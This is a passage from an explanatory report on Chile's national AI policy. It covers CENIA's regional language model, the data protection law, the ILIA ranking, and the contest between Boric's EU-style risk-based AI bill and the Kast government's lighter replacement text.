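In April 2025 the ministry and CENIA signed an agreement with CAF, the regional development bank, which committed US$250,000, a small sum for a language model of this size. The ministry's other contributions were mainly diplomatic and administrative. It signed agreements with Brazil, Peru and several other countries, and it asked Chilean public bodies to let CENIA collect text from their websites. The ministry lists 16 institutions, including itself, and 14 of them gave permission.

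CENIA gathered 18 terabytes of data and made trial models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Spanish accounted for 46.9% of the computing work on the data, English for 28.5%, Portuguese for 22.1%, and code for the rest. More than 50 institutions in 15 countries were collaborating. The ministry planned a public launch in Santiago on 10 February 2026.

The project falls short of its aims in two ways. According to the ministry, the updated plan prioritised models trained on Spanish and indigenous languages. But the data are in Spanish, Portuguese and English, and indigenous peoples are still among the less represented subjects. The ministry also presents the project as a way to reduce technological dependence, but CENIA based the model on Llama 3.3, from the US company Meta, and did the preliminary training on Amazon's cloud service. A computing centre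 at the University of Tarapacá, with 96 advanced AI chips, was meant to take over some of this work but was not yet operating.

Even so, a model that CENIA can adapt with local legal, educational and cultural texts could be useful to public services. How useful depends on whether agencies adopt it and whether it does their tasks better than the alternatives. The figures on data and partners don't measure either.

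### The data protection law

The policy calls on the state to implement data protection rules, and law 21.719 goes further than anything in the plan's published examples. It creates an agency that can fine private organisations. When a public body breaks the rules, its head pays a fine set as a share of their monthly pay. The law also gives people rights over significant automated decisions about them. Neither version of the policy caused the law. It appeared in the gazette in December 2024, but President Michelle Bachelet's government had sent the original bill to Congress in 2017, four years before Chile had an AI policy.

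The law matters for AI because the agency could investigate how a system uses personal data even while Congress is still debating the AI bill. MinCiencia says that in 2023, when members of Congress were already proposing AI rules, it was unclear who would enforce them because Chile lacked a strong data protection authority.

Congress gave public bodies and companies two years to prepare for the law, which was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Even if the law started on time, it is too early to judge its enforcement. According to the *Estrategia de Datos de la Administración del Estado*, in early 2025 the ministry responsible had not begun work on the regulation on how public bodies may share and anonymise personal data, or on encouraging those bodies to appoint data protection officers. Both were due by the end of 2025.

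## How was the update received, and what has happened to it since Boric left office?

UNESCO praised the 2024 update, but few others published detailed reactions. The AI bill followed within days and drew most of the attention. President José Antonio Kast, who succeeded Boric in March 2026, seems to have left the policy in place. But his government wants to replace the bill and sent Congress a more permissive text on 4 December 2026.

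### Praise from UNESCO

Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general at the time, attended the launch at La Moneda. UNESCO's press release (2024) quoted her as calling Chile "a global leader in ethical AI governance" and UNESCO "an essential player" in that success. Gabriela Ramos, an assistant director-general, said the readiness assessment had produced concrete results in Chilean policy and legislation.

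UNESCO had a stake in the policy's success because it wanted other governments to use its readiness assessment and could show them Chile as an early example. Azoulay praised the policy on launch day, when the ministries had barely begun the new plan, so her praise can only apply to the policy's aims and the way the government wrote it. The press release left out the recommendations that Chile had not followed, such as a new governance structure for the policy.

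Science minister Aisén Etcheverry in turn called UNESCO's recommendations "invaluable" in focusing the update, in a comment on the website of the Índice Latinoamericano de IA (ILIA). The ministry and UNESCO had both worked on the update, so neither was an independent judge of it.

### Little published criticism of the 2024 text

Criticism of the first policy is easier to find. Labbé (2022), in *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial: desafíos para la libertad*, used the 2021 text to warn that AI could threaten people's freedom to think for themselves. Derechos Digitales, an independent Chilean organisation that defends human rights online, wrote the undated *Consideraciones críticas sobre el borrador de la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, which seems to be about the draft of the first policy. Similar responses to the 2024 text from digital rights groups or business associations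 are hard to find, which does not mean they approved of it.

Academics were more interested in legislation. A month after the launch, a centre at the Catholic University published *Regulación de IA en Chile* (2024), based on interviews and discussion groups. The study treated the policy as one of Chile's first steps towards regulation, alongside the bills in Congress. By December 2025, another centre at the university had published *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), a paper devoted to the AI bill.

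Companies could influence the bill directly. According to *Proyecto Ley IA*, a slide deck on the Santiago Chamber of Commerce's website, the science ministry ran three working groups on the bill: one for parliamentary advisers, one for experts working with the Senate and one for industry. Business groups probably had little reason to argue in public about the policy, which did not bind them.

It is still fair to criticize the policy for its lack of force. In an opinion column for El Mostrador, *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026), Arturo Jaime Corte Herrera complained that Chile has no common rules requiring anyone to evaluate and audit high-risk systems. Public bodies also don't always have to tell people when such a system has influenced a decision. Boric's government offered the AI bill as its answer, while Kast's government would leave penalties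 to other laws.

### What Chile's first place in ILIA means

ILIA scores countries in Latin America and the Caribbean on enabling factors, on research, development and adoption, and on governance, which are similar to the policy's three axes. Chile has come first in every edition from 2023 to 2026. Corvalán reported that it scored 71.4 points in October 2026, ahead of Brazil and Uruguay.

The same edition found that Chile, though it leads its region, is far behind the European and Asian countries it was compared with in infrastructure, research and the use of AI by businesses. The index's warning about strategies outpacing their funding also applies to Chile.

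Antonia Moreno, ILIA's executive secretary and CENIA's head of public advocacy, told the Chilean radio station Cooperativa that Chile was doing well in the index but still had a lot to do. The station's report, *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen* (2026), noted that Chile was behind leaders such as Singapore in education, and that Moreno wanted faster progress on technical and school training.

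CENIA advised on the 2024 update through its director, Álvaro Soto, and also helps to score Chile in the ranking. The ranking is therefore not a fully independent assessment of the policy, though this is no evidence that CENIA favours Chile.

The government has credited its own work for Chile's leading position. Radio Nuevo Mundo's report on the launch, *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026* (2024), said the 2021 policy had allowed Chile to reach that position. Etcheverry similarly wrote in her foreword to *Política Nacional de IA* (2025) that initiatives since 2021 had made Chile a regional leader.

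The ILIA ranking cannot show whether Chile's AI policy improved its position. The first edition came out in 2023, so there is no score from before the 2021 policy to compare with. Chile also already ranked first before the government finished the 2024 update, so the update cannot explain how it got there. Chile's good internet connections and established universities would have helped it even without a policy. Brazil also adopted a national strategy in 2021, yet it ranks below Chile.

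ILIA's governance score is also somewhat circular, because it takes account of whether a country has a national AI strategy. A government can gain points by publishing one, even if no company or public service changes what it does. A better test would track a specific measure, such as the share of firms using AI, before and after the policy, and compare the change with that in similar countries. Even then, it would be hard to separate the policy's effect from the worldwide spread of generative AI.

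### The AI bill

The bill put the policy's call for a "comprehensive regulatory framework" into legislative form. In his message to Congress, which Diario Constitucional reproduced, Boric wrote that the results of UNESCO's assessment had led to both the policy update and the need for regulation. According to *Proyecto Ley IA*, the bill also took account of recommendations from the council that advised on the update. The bill's guiding principles, including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination, closely resemble the policy's seven guidelines. Another of its aims is consumer protection, which the ministry had dropped from the 2024 policy.

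The bill follows the European Union's AI Act. It sorts systems into four levels of risk, and the more harm a system could do, the more duties fall on those who develop or use it. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The bill bans systems that violate fundamental rights. Examples are social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour, and manipulation that causes harm. It also bans identifying people remotely in public places in real time, for example by their faces, with narrow exceptions.
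- **High risk:** Stricter limits and heavier duties apply to systems used in education, employment, health and public order. A program that ranks job applicants would probably be in this group.
- **Limited risk and no evident risk:** These two levels cover systems that could do less harm, and their duties are lighter.

The rules would apply to suppliers, importers and distributors of AI systems, and to organisations that deploy them. A new authority would audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, about US$1.4 million at December 2026 values.

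Deputies merged Boric's bill with an earlier one from 2023. The Chamber of Deputies has passed the merged bill, and the Senate is now reviewing it. The Senate's future challenges committee waited for a replacement text that Kast's government had promised. When the text did not arrive, the committee unanimously approved the existing bill in principle. The opinion column *Ley de IA en Chile* (Gandolfi, 2026) dates the vote to 26 October.

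A vote like this supports having a law on the subject without settling any of its articles. Gandolfi warned readers not to mistake the vote for a finished law, and argued that Chile needs rules that protect people while it develops its own AI capacity. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, and the government submitted its text that day. Senators must now settle the wording, and the full Senate must vote on it. If the Senate changes the bill the Chamber passed, it will go back to the deputies.

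### The Kast government's replacement text

Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, wants to replace the whole bill. She called Boric's version "incongruente" (inconsistent) and objected to its focus on preventing risks and banning uses, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She preferred the approaches of the United States and Singapore, which she associated with encouraging investment and innovation.

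| | Boric's bill | Kast government's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign models | European Union | United States and Singapore |
| Main approach | More duties for riskier systems | A flexible law that allows AI without prior authorisation |
| Risk categories | Four | None, according to the minister's plans in October |
| Penalties | Fines from a new authority | Left to general laws and laws for particular sectors |

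The main dispute is whether the state should set special duties for risky systems in advance or rely mostly on other laws when something goes wrong. Supporters of Boric's approach can point out that an applicant rejected by a faulty program may never find out why, so a complaint afterwards is a poor remedy. Supporters of Kast's approach can answer that small Chilean firms may struggle with rules designed for the European market. The difference may be smaller in practice, since UNESCO described Boric's bill as a mix of self-regulation and risk-based rules.

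In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026), experts warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. José Montalva Feuerhake argued in an opinion column for El Mostrador, *El Gobierno ya eligió su camino en la IA* (2026), that if the government prefers faster adoption and lighter rules, it should defend that choice openly and state its limits.

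Lincolao called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma in her interview with Gómez (*Ximena Lincolao*, 2026). She said the debate needed a less fearful tone because "el miedo paraliza" (fear paralyses). Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) quoted her as wanting to enable development, testing and experimentation at every level. These remarks explain her priorities but do not address the experts' concern about who would protect people from a harmful system.

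The text took longer than planned. At the end of August the government expected to present it within days. *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that Lincolao travelled to Washington in September with a delegation that wanted to learn about standards and governance. By early November, Kast's own advisers, the Finance Ministry and the ministry that manages the president's legislative agenda had raised legal, technical and financial objections to her draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One proposal would have let technology firms deduct the full cost of investments from their taxable profits at once, and officials worried about the lost revenue.

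The tax proposal seems to have been at least postponed. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, reported that the text sent to Congress leaves tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works for later debate. The text focuses strongly on the state's own use of AI, which was also one of the more practical parts of the 2024 policy. Minister Lincolao said it enshrines the freedom to innovate.

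Relying on other laws for penalties will work only where those laws are in force. For automated decisions about people, the obvious one is the data protection law, but in October a Senate committee backed the idea of delaying it until December 2027, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). If Congress passes both proposals, people could wait another year for one of the main protections the government's approach depends on.

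Separate bills also address some of the policy's themes. Finance minister Jorge Quiroz promised a third version of an article on AI and intellectual property for the government's large economic reform. Members of the Senate's finance committee doubted that it belonged there, according to El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026). In July, 128 deputies voted for the general idea of a bill on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). The bill would place requirements on platforms and content creators, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026), whereas the policy's objective on disinformation offers only research and education.

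### Decree 12 and the action plan under Kast

Decree 12 is probably still in force, because there is no public sign that Kast has repealed or replaced it. Its wording may not constrain the new government much, because the Diario Oficial text calls for a comprehensive regulatory framework without specifying how strict it should be. The government could therefore present its own bill as carrying out that objective.

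The new government is closer in spirit to the 2021 policy, which aimed for regulatory certainty. Lincolao accepts that AI will increase unemployment and wants to respond with training. She also expects workers to teach themselves, and mentioned YouTube as one way to do it. The 2024 policy includes training too, but it also has an objective to review and update labour law.

It is less clear what has happened to the 177 measures. There is no readily available progress report from Kast's government, and no announcement that it has dropped the plan.
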